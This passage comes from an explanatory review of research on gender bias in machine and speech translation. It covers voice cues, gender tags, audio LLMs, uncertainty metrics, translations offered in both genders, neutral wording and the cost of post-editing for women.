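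Quality scores can hide these errors. The encoder–decoder has the lowest COMET score of the three systems but is by far the most accurate about women. In *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether automatic scoring methods score the correct MuST-SHE translation higher than its gender-swapped copy. A widely used text-based method did so in 55 to 62 percent of pairs, depending on the language. BLASER, which also receives the audio, did so in only 52 percent. A developer who chose between systems by such scores could easily pick the one that misgenders more women.

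### Does encoding gender make a system fairer?

Across the three systems and three languages, Fucci and colleagues found that the probe's score almost perfectly predicted gender accuracy (R² = 0.99). They conclude that encoding gender makes translation fairer to women, contrary to the common view that removing gender information makes language technology fairer.

Although the correlation has nine data points, it mostly compares three systems, because each system's probe scores and accuracies are similar in all three languages. Within the encoder–decoder, the probe did best on the Italian test set and worst on the Spanish one, while gender accuracy was highest in Spanish. The systems also differ in their training data and decoders. Fucci and colleagues acknowledge that correlation is not causation, but still think the systems probably use the voice. They propose amnesic probing as a next step.

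The encoder–decoder's remaining errors show that a decoder can fail to use gender information that the probe detects. In 104 cases across the three languages, the probe correctly identified the speaker as a woman but the translation used a masculine form. The opposite error, a feminine form for a correctly identified man, occurred only 10 times. In one case, a woman called herself "a researcher, a professor and a new parent", and the Italian translation used the feminine "ricercatrice" for researcher but the masculine "professore" for professor. The voice was the same for both words, so the difference probably came from what the decoder had learned about each profession.

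### Which part of the audio decides the form

Conti and colleagues studied the same encoder–decoder by changing its input. They also tested Conformer models, which use a different type of encoder but were trained on the same TED talks. They gave both kinds of model sentences like "I have become a student", where Italian uses "diventata" for a woman and "diventato" for a man.

Their test of the decoder without audio, described earlier, revealed a masculine bias. To measure its strength, they calculated

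masculine preference = P(masculine form) / (P(masculine form) + P(feminine form))

For the encoder–decoder, the average was between 0.74 and 0.81, depending on the language. This imbalance is stronger than in the training data, where 68 to 71 percent of the occurrences of these words were masculine. But the system doesn't simply copy the more common form of each word. Of the 501 feminine words it produced in the three languages, 443 appeared more often in the masculine in its training data.

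In one example, the decoder alone gave the masculine "diventato" a preference of 0.85, but with the audio the feminine "diventata" reached 0.99. The log-odds of the feminine form rose from −1.7 to 4.6. This shift is much larger than the strong cue of 4 in the invented model, although it reflects the words in the recording as well as the voice.

The Conformers had a weaker masculine preference without audio, at 0.63 to 0.64, but were much less accurate for women, at 39 to 50 percent. Their final choices also followed the decoder's preference more closely. A weak masculine preference therefore does not guarantee good results for women if the system makes little use of the audio.

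To find out which sounds matter, Conti and colleagues masked many different regions of the spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. They scored each region's influence on gender by how the relative probabilities of the masculine and feminine forms changed. Masking the highest-scoring 1 to 20 percent of the spectrogram reversed the gender of the translated word in 37 to 47 percent of cases, depending on the model and language.

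In the encoder–decoder, the word "I" had the highest score in 36 to 46 percent of the reversed cases, and all self-referring words together, including "my" and "I'm", accounted for 43 to 54 percent. "I" has no gender in English, but the speaker says it in their own voice. Conti and colleagues conclude that the system uses it much as a text translation model uses "she", to link a word like "become" to a person of a particular gender. In the Conformers, self-referring words had the highest score in only 15 to 20 percent of reversed cases.

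The most influential frequencies were those of the formants, the resonances of the throat and mouth that distinguish one vowel from another. Earlier research had assumed that translation systems rely on pitch. Formants and pitch both tend to be higher in women's voices. For masculine words, influence peaked at about 500–900 and 1,200–1,600 Hz, and for feminine words at about 800–1,100 and 1,400–1,800 Hz. Pitch may still contribute, because the masked regions nearly always included part of its range.

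These experiments go further than a probe because changing the audio changed the translation. But masking "I" removes the word as well as the voice saying it, so the system may lose information about whom "become" describes. Replacing "son" with an unknown word in the French experiments created the same problem. Masking also reversed 52 to 67 percent of the encoder–decoder's feminine choices but only 19 to 25 percent of its masculine ones. A system with a masculine default would tend to produce this result whenever it lost any useful information. Recordings of the same words in a different voice would be closer to the "he" and "she" minimal pairs, since only the voice would change.

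### A voice is not a gender

The correct form depends on how the speaker wishes to be described, and the speaker's voice is only indirect evidence of that. Gaido and colleagues warn that systems relying on voice may misgender transgender people, children and people with vocal impairments. Children's voices are typically high, so software that relies on pitch has trouble distinguishing them from women's voices.

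We can learn little about these risks from test results. Gaido and colleagues found almost no such speakers in the TED data, so a system could score 100 percent on MuST-SHE and still misgender most of them. A person whose voice the system misclassifies would also probably face the same mistake in every conversation.

A similar objection applied to inferring gender from first names. A voice, like a name, belongs to the individual, so it is better evidence of gender than the fact that most mechanics are men. But a voice is much harder to change than a name, which many people choose for themselves. In the terms of Kilbertus and colleagues, the voice is a proxy for the speaker's gender, and a translation that depends on it treats people unequally according to how typical they sound for their gender.

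Ignoring the voice doesn't prevent misgendering either. SeamlessM4T, which barely uses it, gave the wrong gender to about 86 percent of the scored words about women, compared with 21 percent for the encoder–decoder. For most of the women in this test, inferring gender from the voice is clearly better than defaulting to masculine forms.

Even so, neither team recommends inferring gender from the speaker's voice. Fucci and colleagues say that the inferred gender may not match the speaker's identity. Conti and colleagues object that the practice risks equating gender with sex. They want their findings to give developers more control, so that a system could follow a user's specified pronouns or use neutral wording when the gender is unknown.

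### Telling the system the speaker's gender

The argument that a correct translation requires encoded gender doesn't depend on where the information comes from. A user can declare their gender, and the system can receive it as a tag with the sentence.

Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way (2019), in *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation*, tried this in text translation with speeches from the European Parliament. They put "FEMALE" or "MALE" before each English sentence and trained systems for ten target languages. The labels came from a dataset of predicted genders, not from the politicians themselves. In French, the tag raised the BLEU score from 37.8 to 39.3 overall, and from 37.3 to 38.6 for sentences in which a woman used "I". The Spanish score did not improve, although Spanish also marks the speaker's gender.

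The tag also changed the choice of words. Vanmassenhove and colleagues discuss two French translations of "I think", "je pense" and the more confident "je crois". In their data, "crois" ranked higher among men's most-used words than among women's. They see matching such preferences as a possible benefit of the tag. But a system that learned this pattern could make a woman sound less sure of herself than she was, just as a system might turn "assistente" into "segretaria" for a woman. French grammar ties the choice between "heureux" and "heureuse" (happy) to the speaker's gender, but not the choice between "pense" and "crois".

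Users can also add a tag without retraining the model. *Filling Gender & Number Gaps in Neural Machine Translation* tested its short hints on the same French speeches with Google Translate. The hints raised the BLEU score by 0.9 points for female speakers and 0.6 for male speakers, bringing both to 39.95.

Gaido and colleagues gave direct speech translation systems the speaker's gender in two ways. One system received a gender tag with each sentence. The other approach used two specialised models, one trained further on talks by women and the other on talks by men, and chose between them based on the speaker's declared gender. Without gender information, their system's accuracy for women was 34 percent in Italian and 32 percent in French. The specialised models raised it to 80 and 79 percent, with no loss of overall translation quality.

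They then gave the wrong gender for each speaker, to simulate people whose voices don't match their gender. The table shows how often the output followed the declared gender.

| Target | System | Declared "she", woman's voice | Declared "she", man's voice | Declared "he", man's voice | Declared "he", woman's voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | Tag | 69.8% | 45.8% | 63.7% | 38.2% |
| Italian | Specialised models | 79.8% | 64.6% | 95.1% | 94.2% |
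| French | Tag | 65.8% | 45.1% | 75.0% | 55.8% |
| French | Specialised models | 79.3% | 59.7% | 93.8% | 94.3% |

When the tag and voice disagreed, the tagged system followed the tag at most about half the time. Gaido and colleagues conclude that the specialised models rely only on the declared gender. That fits the results for "he", but for "she" the models' accuracy fell by 15 points in Italian and 20 in French when the voice was a man's. Differences in the content of the men's sentences may explain part of the drop, but a transgender woman with a low voice could still get the wrong form in more than a third of cases.

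*Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It* (2020) points out that a tag applied to a whole sentence can cause errors when the sentence mentions someone else. Bentivogli and colleagues thought this explained why their tagged cascade produced slightly fewer correct words in Category 2, where speakers describe other people. But the tagged cascade also produced slightly fewer words of the wrong gender. Its gender accuracy for feminine words was 75 percent in Italian and 79 percent in French, compared with 76 and 78 percent without the tag, so the speaker's tag had little effect on how the system described other people on this test.

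### Speech-capable language models

Large language models that accept audio differ widely in how well they recognise a speaker's gender. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) tested three of them on 180 recordings. Qwen3-Omni was right 98.3 percent of the time, OmniVinci 78.3 percent and LFM2-Audio 50.0 percent, which is chance level.

A model that can recognise a speaker's gender from their voice may still follow a stereotype. In *Voice or Stereotype?*, Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) had male and female synthetic voices read passages about stereotypically masculine, neutral or feminine topics, without any gendered words about the speaker. They asked five models for the speaker's gender. OpenAI's GPT-4o-audio was wrong 2 percent of the time when the topic and voice agreed, and 90 percent when they conflicted. Kimi-Audio made no errors on conflicting passages in English or Spanish, although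 it was wrong on about 55 percent of those in Mandarin. Liu and colleagues' claim that every model judges by the content and not the voice is therefore too strong.

The models also translated the Spanish and Mandarin passages into English without using gendered pronouns for the speaker. English doesn't need any when the speaker says "I", so this doesn't show what the models would do in French. If the topic influenced their choice between "né" and "née" as strongly as it did their direct answers, they would often use the masculine form for a woman talking about engineering.

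In *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods* (October 2026), Al Ali, Libovický and Lauscher tested the effect of erasing gender information from audio-enabled LLMs. They attached a gender classifier to the audio encoder and trained the encoder to make the classifier fail, while continuing to train the model on ordinary audio tasks. They measured stereotyping by asking the model which of two words, such as "collaborative" or "independent", better described the speaker. A score of zero means the model's choices didn't depend on the speaker's gender in a stereotyped way.

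| Model | Version | Speaker's gender identified | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | Original | 81.5% | 0.40 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Gender erased | 46.0% | 0.10 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Retrained to ignore gender | 70.4% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Original | 99.9% | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Gender erased | 54.5% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Retrained to ignore gender | 99.9% | 0.22 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni | Original | 96.4% | 0.25 |
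| Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni | Gender erased | 50.8% | 0.18 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni | Retrained to ignore gender | 93.4% | 0.21 |

Erasure reduced stereotyping in all three models but made them worse at referring to the speaker. When asked to describe a voice, Qwen2-Audio and Nemotron used the wrong pronoun more often, and Qwen3-Omni more often avoided pronouns. A model can avoid pronouns in English, but the usual French translation of "I was born" requires it to choose a gender for the speaker. Nemotron still used the correct pronoun in 72 percent of cases, so erasure had not removed all the gender information.

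The third version of each model was meant to recognise gender but ignore it when it was irrelevant. Al Ali and colleagues trained it to imitate the erased model on questions that might invite stereotypes and the original model on everything else. Qwen3-Omni still identified gender perfectly, but its stereotype score fell only from 0.24 to 0.22. The method reduced stereotyping more in Qwen2-Audio, where the score fell from 0.40 to 0.23, but the model's accuracy in recognising gender dropped by 11 points.

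## Sentences that do not state gender

"The doctor finished the shift" doesn't indicate the doctor's gender, but a Spanish translation normally has to choose between "el médico" and "la médica". Translating the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" into English creates the same problem, because "o" can mean "he" or "she".

The argument that a correct translation requires encoded gender depends on a cue that makes one gendered form right and the other wrong. These sentences contain no such cue, so the argument doesn't apply to them, and the most a model can encode about the doctor's gender is an expectation about doctors in general. The case for calling encoded gender a harmful bias is therefore as strong here as it was for fixed word embeddings.

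However, erasing the expectation from the source representation might not stop the model from guessing a gender. In the French experiments, the preference for "his" after "l'artiste" seemed to come from English word statistics that the decoder had learned. The model also needs to recognise when a sentence doesn't state gender, so that it can treat it differently from "The doctor finished her shift".

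Most systems assign a gender when the source sentence does not state one. In *ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) found that ChatGPT translated neutral pronouns in Bengali and five other languages into English as "he" for doctors and "she" for nurses. The Prior Bias scores of Llama 2 and the Tower models showed a strong masculine default, and Rescigno and colleagues found one in both models they tested.

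### Confident with a cue, uncertain without one

When a sentence does not state gender, accuracy can't be scored because neither gender is an error. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2026) instead measure how certain a model is, in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*. They propose that an unbiased model should prefer the correct form when there is a gender cue and be less certain when there is none.

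Their measure is based on entropy, H, which is higher when a model is less certain. For two forms, it is the function h(a) from Fano's inequality. A 50/50 split has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 90/10 split has 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47 bits. The researchers then compare clear sentences with ambiguous ones:

ΔH = (H of clear − H of ambiguous) / average of the two

A negative value means the model is less certain when the gender is unstated, as it should be. The table applies the formula to three imaginary models that translate a sentence about a mechanic.

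| Model | Feminine/masculine with "she" | Feminine/masculine with "they" | H, clear | H, ambiguous | ΔH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90/10 | 50/50 | 0.47 | 1.00 | −0.72 |
| B | 50/50 | 10/90 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| C | 99/1 | 5/95 | 0.08 | 0.29 | −1.12 |

Model A behaves as intended. Model B splits probability fairly evenly between the masculine and feminine forms when the mechanic is clearly a woman, but favors the masculine form when the mechanic's gender is unspecified. Model C has the best ΔH even though it makes 95 percent of unspecified mechanics men, because its predictions favor one gender even more strongly when there is a gender cue. A good ΔH therefore doesn't prove that a model treats the two genders equally.

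For real systems, Staliūnaitė and colleagues sampled 128 translations of each sentence. They tried grouping these by the gender of the noun, but preferred a version of entropy that compares whole translations and gives less weight to differences between similar ones. This measure can also detect gender in verbs, and on clear sentences it ranked the systems in much the same order as gender accuracy did.

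The paper tests OPUS-MT, a debiased version of it, M2M100 and Tower+ (9 billion parameters) on WinoMT sentences containing "he", "she" or "they". The table gives accuracy on the clear sentences and ΔH, recalculated here from the published entropies. The paper's published ΔH values don't follow its formula consistently. Those for Tower+ are plain differences, which makes them look much larger.

| System | Spanish accuracy | Spanish ΔH | French accuracy | French ΔH | Ukrainian accuracy | Ukrainian ΔH | Russian accuracy | Russian ΔH |
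|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 68.0% | 0.09 | 64.3% | 0.22 | 45.3% | −0.10 | 48.6% | −0.07 |
| OPUS-MT, debiased | 68.1% | 0.09 | 64.8% | 0.11 | 46.1% | −0.08 | 48.4% | 0.08 |
| M2M100 | 70.8% | 0.21 | 61.7% | 0.15 | 47.8% | −0.11 | 48.5% | −0.22 |
| Tower+ | 86.9% | −0.09 | 75.8% | −0.24 | 57.6% | −0.16 | 51.4% | −0.14 |

Tower+ is the most accurate system in every language and the only one with a negative ΔH in all four. It also has a negative ΔH on a second test set, with translations into Spanish, German, Italian and Greek. But accuracy on sentences where the gender is clear doesn't reliably predict whether a system will be properly uncertain when it is ambiguous. The other three systems are much more accurate in Spanish and French than in Ukrainian and Russian, yet in Spanish and French they are more certain when the gender is unstated than when it is clear.

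The entropy scores also include variation unrelated to gender. For "The mechanic called to inform someone that they had completed the repair", OPUS-MT always used a masculine noun in all four languages. The entropy of the noun's gender was therefore zero, but the reported scores were 0.74 in Spanish and 2.38 in Ukrainian. "They" can also be read as a plural, which could add variety to the ambiguous translations and make ΔH look better than it should.

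When the mechanic's pronoun was "she", 43 of OPUS-MT's 128 Spanish translations used the feminine noun, which gives an entropy of 0.92 bits. When the gender was unspecified, OPUS-MT always used the masculine noun. Much like model B, it thus had high uncertainty when the mechanic was clearly a woman and no uncertainty when the sentence left the gender open.

### What debiasing changed

The debiased version of OPUS-MT applies the correction by Bolukbasi and colleagues to the encoder's vectors for occupation words. The correction changed accuracy on clear sentences by less than one percentage point in every language. On ambiguous sentences, where it should have helped most, it instead made the model's predictions more certain in three of the four languages. Entropy fell from 1.12 to 0.89 in Spanish, 1.43 to 1.08 in French and 1.68 to 0.97 in Russian, and hardly changed in Ukrainian.

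ΔH improved clearly only in French, where entropy fell even more on the clear sentences. In Russian, ΔH changed from negative to positive. Staliūnaitė and colleagues conclude that debiasing affects clear and ambiguous sentences differently.

Debiasing improved the Ukrainian translations of the mechanic sentence with "she", raising the number of feminine nouns from 72 to 128 out of 128. But with "they", which does not state the mechanic's gender, the noun changed from always masculine to always feminine, so the debiased model still assigned the mechanic a single gender every time.

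### Showing both forms or asking the user

An earlier version of the same research, *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos, 2025), recommends that a model ask for clarification or offer several translations when the source is ambiguous. Even a properly uncertain model, with a 50/50 split between genders, misgenders many people if it outputs only one form.

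Google Translate began showing both forms in 2018, for single English words in four target languages and for sentences translated from Turkish into English. Johnson (2018), in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, describes three steps for Turkish sentences:

1. A classifier decides whether the Turkish leaves the gender open. A list of pronouns isn't sufficient, because "Biliyor mu?" ("Does he or she know?") contains none. Google estimated that about 10 percent of Turkish queries were ambiguous.
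2. The translation model produces a feminine and a masculine version, each requested with a tag.
3. A final check rejects the pair if the two versions differ in anything except gender, such as "really" in one and "actually" in the other.

The second step works only if the model can encode and use the requested gender, so completely erasing gender information would also disable this step. The third step uses the same standard as the earlier test with "assistente" and "segretaria".

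The model produced the requested gender 99 percent of the time, but users saw both forms for only about 60 percent of eligible queries because the final check was strict. *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) reports a simpler method that translates once and then rewrites the result with the other gender. The paper defines bias as choosing a gender that the source leaves unspecified. By that measure, the new method reduced bias by at least 90 percent for Hungarian, Finnish and Persian, and by 95 percent for Turkish. When the system showed both forms, it was right to do so 97 percent of the time.

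Google Translate still offers both masculine and feminine forms only in some cases. According to its help page in June 2026, it did so for single words in several languages, but for short phrases and sentences in fewer languages. Sometimes the user gets only one form, with a message that gender-specific translations are limited.

A sentence may also mention several people. "The secretary was angry with the boss" has four possible Spanish translations, but earlier methods offered only two, with both people as men or both as women. Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, trained models to write a single translation with the choices built in:

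(El secretario / La secretaria) estaba (enojado / enojada) con (el jefe / la jefa)

The model also links each pair of forms to a person, so "secretaria" and "enojada" (angry) change together. A user could then choose each person's gender separately, without reading 2ⁿ translations for n people.

Garg and colleagues tested the models in six target languages, using some sentences that left gender ambiguous and others that made it clear. The best version offered alternatives for 77 to 94 percent of the sentences that needed them, depending on the language. Of the sentences for which it offered alternatives, 81 to 94 percent needed them. General translation quality fell by at most 0.7 BLEU points.

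Asking the user which gender is meant, or letting them choose between gendered forms, works well for someone translating their own biography. It helps less when a reader translates a news article about a doctor they have never heard of, and it isn't practical when software translates thousands of documents without a user present.

### Writing neutrally

Neutral wording avoids the choice between masculine and feminine. For "pensioners", an Italian translator can write "le persone pensionate" ("pensioned people") instead of the masculine "i pensionati". The noun "persone" is grammatically feminine, but it can refer to people of any gender.

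Neutral wording is inappropriate when the source states the gender. If the source calls a Commissioner "he", the neutral "il membro della Commissione" ("the member of the Commission") leaves out his gender, though it isn't false. GeNTE, an English–Italian test set of European Parliament sentences, therefore has equal numbers of sentences with and without stated gender. *GFG -- Gender-Fair Generation* (2024) explains that the two halves test whether a system writes neutrally only when it should.

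In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) extended GeNTE to Spanish, German and Greek, with 1,500 sentences per language. They tested five open language models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. Each model had to label the source as "gendered" or "neutral" and then translate it accordingly. GPT-4o judged the translations, and its judgments matched human annotators' 92 percent of the time.

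The models recognised unstated gender well, with average F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94 for the labels. They also usually translated stated gender correctly. But after labelling a sentence "neutral", they often wrote a gendered translation. For many combinations of model and language, the translation matched the "neutral" label less than half the time.

Savoldi and colleagues then estimated how much each part of the input contributed to the translations by Qwen 2.5 72B, the best of the five. The "neutral" label contributed about equally whether the translation was neutral or gendered. As in the French experiments, the model had relevant information that it did not reliably use.

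The labels may also overstate how well the models recognize ambiguity. Qwen seemed to treat a sentence as neutral if it contained no words like "he" or "her". That works on this test because the researchers edited the sentences so that everyone in a given sentence needs the same treatment. It would fail on the sentence about the analyst and the librarian, which states only the librarian's gender.

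Automatic quality scores give developers little reason to fix these problems. *FairQE* tested five scoring systems on translations of sentences with no gender cue. All five gave neutral translations lower average scores than gendered ones, by about 1 to 6 percent. They also scored feminine versions below masculine ones, by almost 10 percent in the worst case.

### What the corrections cost users

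In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi and colleagues measured the work that this guessing creates. They asked 74 professional translators and 14 high-school students to correct translations by Google Translate. In each set of 250 sentences, one participant edited each translation to make the person a woman, and a different participant edited it to make the person a man. Each participant did as much feminine editing as masculine. The table gives the total time in hours and minutes, and the number of sentences that needed changes.

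| Target and source sentences | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Changed, feminine | Changed, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender stated | 2:58 | 2:11 | 142 | 83 |
| Italian, speaker's gender unstated | 2:33 | 1:27 | 226 | 58 |
| Italian, gender unstated | 2:38 | 0:57 | 243 | 70 |
| Spanish, gender unstated | 2:13 | 1:13 | 242 | 93 |
| German, gender unstated | 2:12 | 0:30 | 228 | 40 |
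| Italian, gender unstated, students | 2:08 | 0:29 | 242 | 38 |

On average, feminine versions took more than twice as long as masculine ones and required about three times as much editing. The time gap was smallest, at 36 percent, when the source stated the gender. In the third row, a feminine version took about 24 seconds longer per sentence. The students changed almost only gendered words, so their results come closest to separating the effort of fixing wrong gender from that of fixing other errors.

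The extra work also costs money. Under a pricing scheme based on the amount of editing, the feminine versions of an average Italian set would cost €202.63 and the masculine ones €177.30. This 14 percent difference depends on a threshold in the scheme, which the feminine versions only just exceeded. If the client pays a fixed price per word, the translator does the extra work without extra pay.

Every test sentence required a choice of gender, so the gap would be smaller in ordinary text. The study measured how much editing Google Translate's output needed but didn't examine the system's vectors, so it can't show whether gender in the source representation caused the masculine default. But it provides direct evidence that guessing gender harms users. Common automatic measures largely miss this harm, as the difference in BLEU between feminine and masculine versions correlated only weakly (−0.19)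 with the difference in editing.

### People who are neither men nor women

Offering a masculine and a feminine form doesn't help a non-binary person if neither is correct. Google left non-binary gender out of its 2018 launch, and most tests of translation models also allow only two genders. *What the Harm?* excluded non-binary forms because they aren't standardised and because participants' familiarity with them would have affected the editing times. A probe trained with only two labels must classify every person as masculine or feminine, whatever the vectors contain.

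English "they" complicates the distinction between stated and unstated gender. If it refers to someone known to be non-binary, it is a gender cue, and the necessity argument applies again. A system that translates "he", "she" and "they" into three different forms needs to distinguish all three in the source representation. But "they" can also refer to a person whose gender the writer doesn't know, and a single sentence often doesn't make clear which the writer meant.

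Neutral wording suits both meanings. However, Savoldi and colleagues' *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* distinguishes neutral wording from new pronouns and endings, which are meant to make non-binary people visible. One example is the French pronoun "iel", which combines "il" (he) and "elle" (she).

Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre (2025), in *FairTranslate*, tested whether four open language models would use inclusive French forms, such as "diététicien.ne" for a dietitian referred to as "they". Of the 2,418 English sentences in their test set, 806 had French reference translations with these forms. When simply asked to translate, each model used an inclusive form in zero to five of the 806. When the prompt asked for a translation without gender bias and listed the French forms, the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, used them in 86, or about 11 percent.

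The prompt may have reduced the models' use of inclusive forms, because it told them to use these forms only if explicitly requested. Jourdan and colleagues added this restriction because the models had otherwise started to write everything neutrally. Some of the 806 English sentences also contained no gender cue, so a translation without an inclusive form wasn't necessarily wrong.

French inclusive forms are recent and vary widely, but that can't explain every failure. Ghosh and Caliskan found that ChatGPT also failed to translate English "they" into the gender-neutral pronouns of languages like Bengali, where those pronouns are standard.
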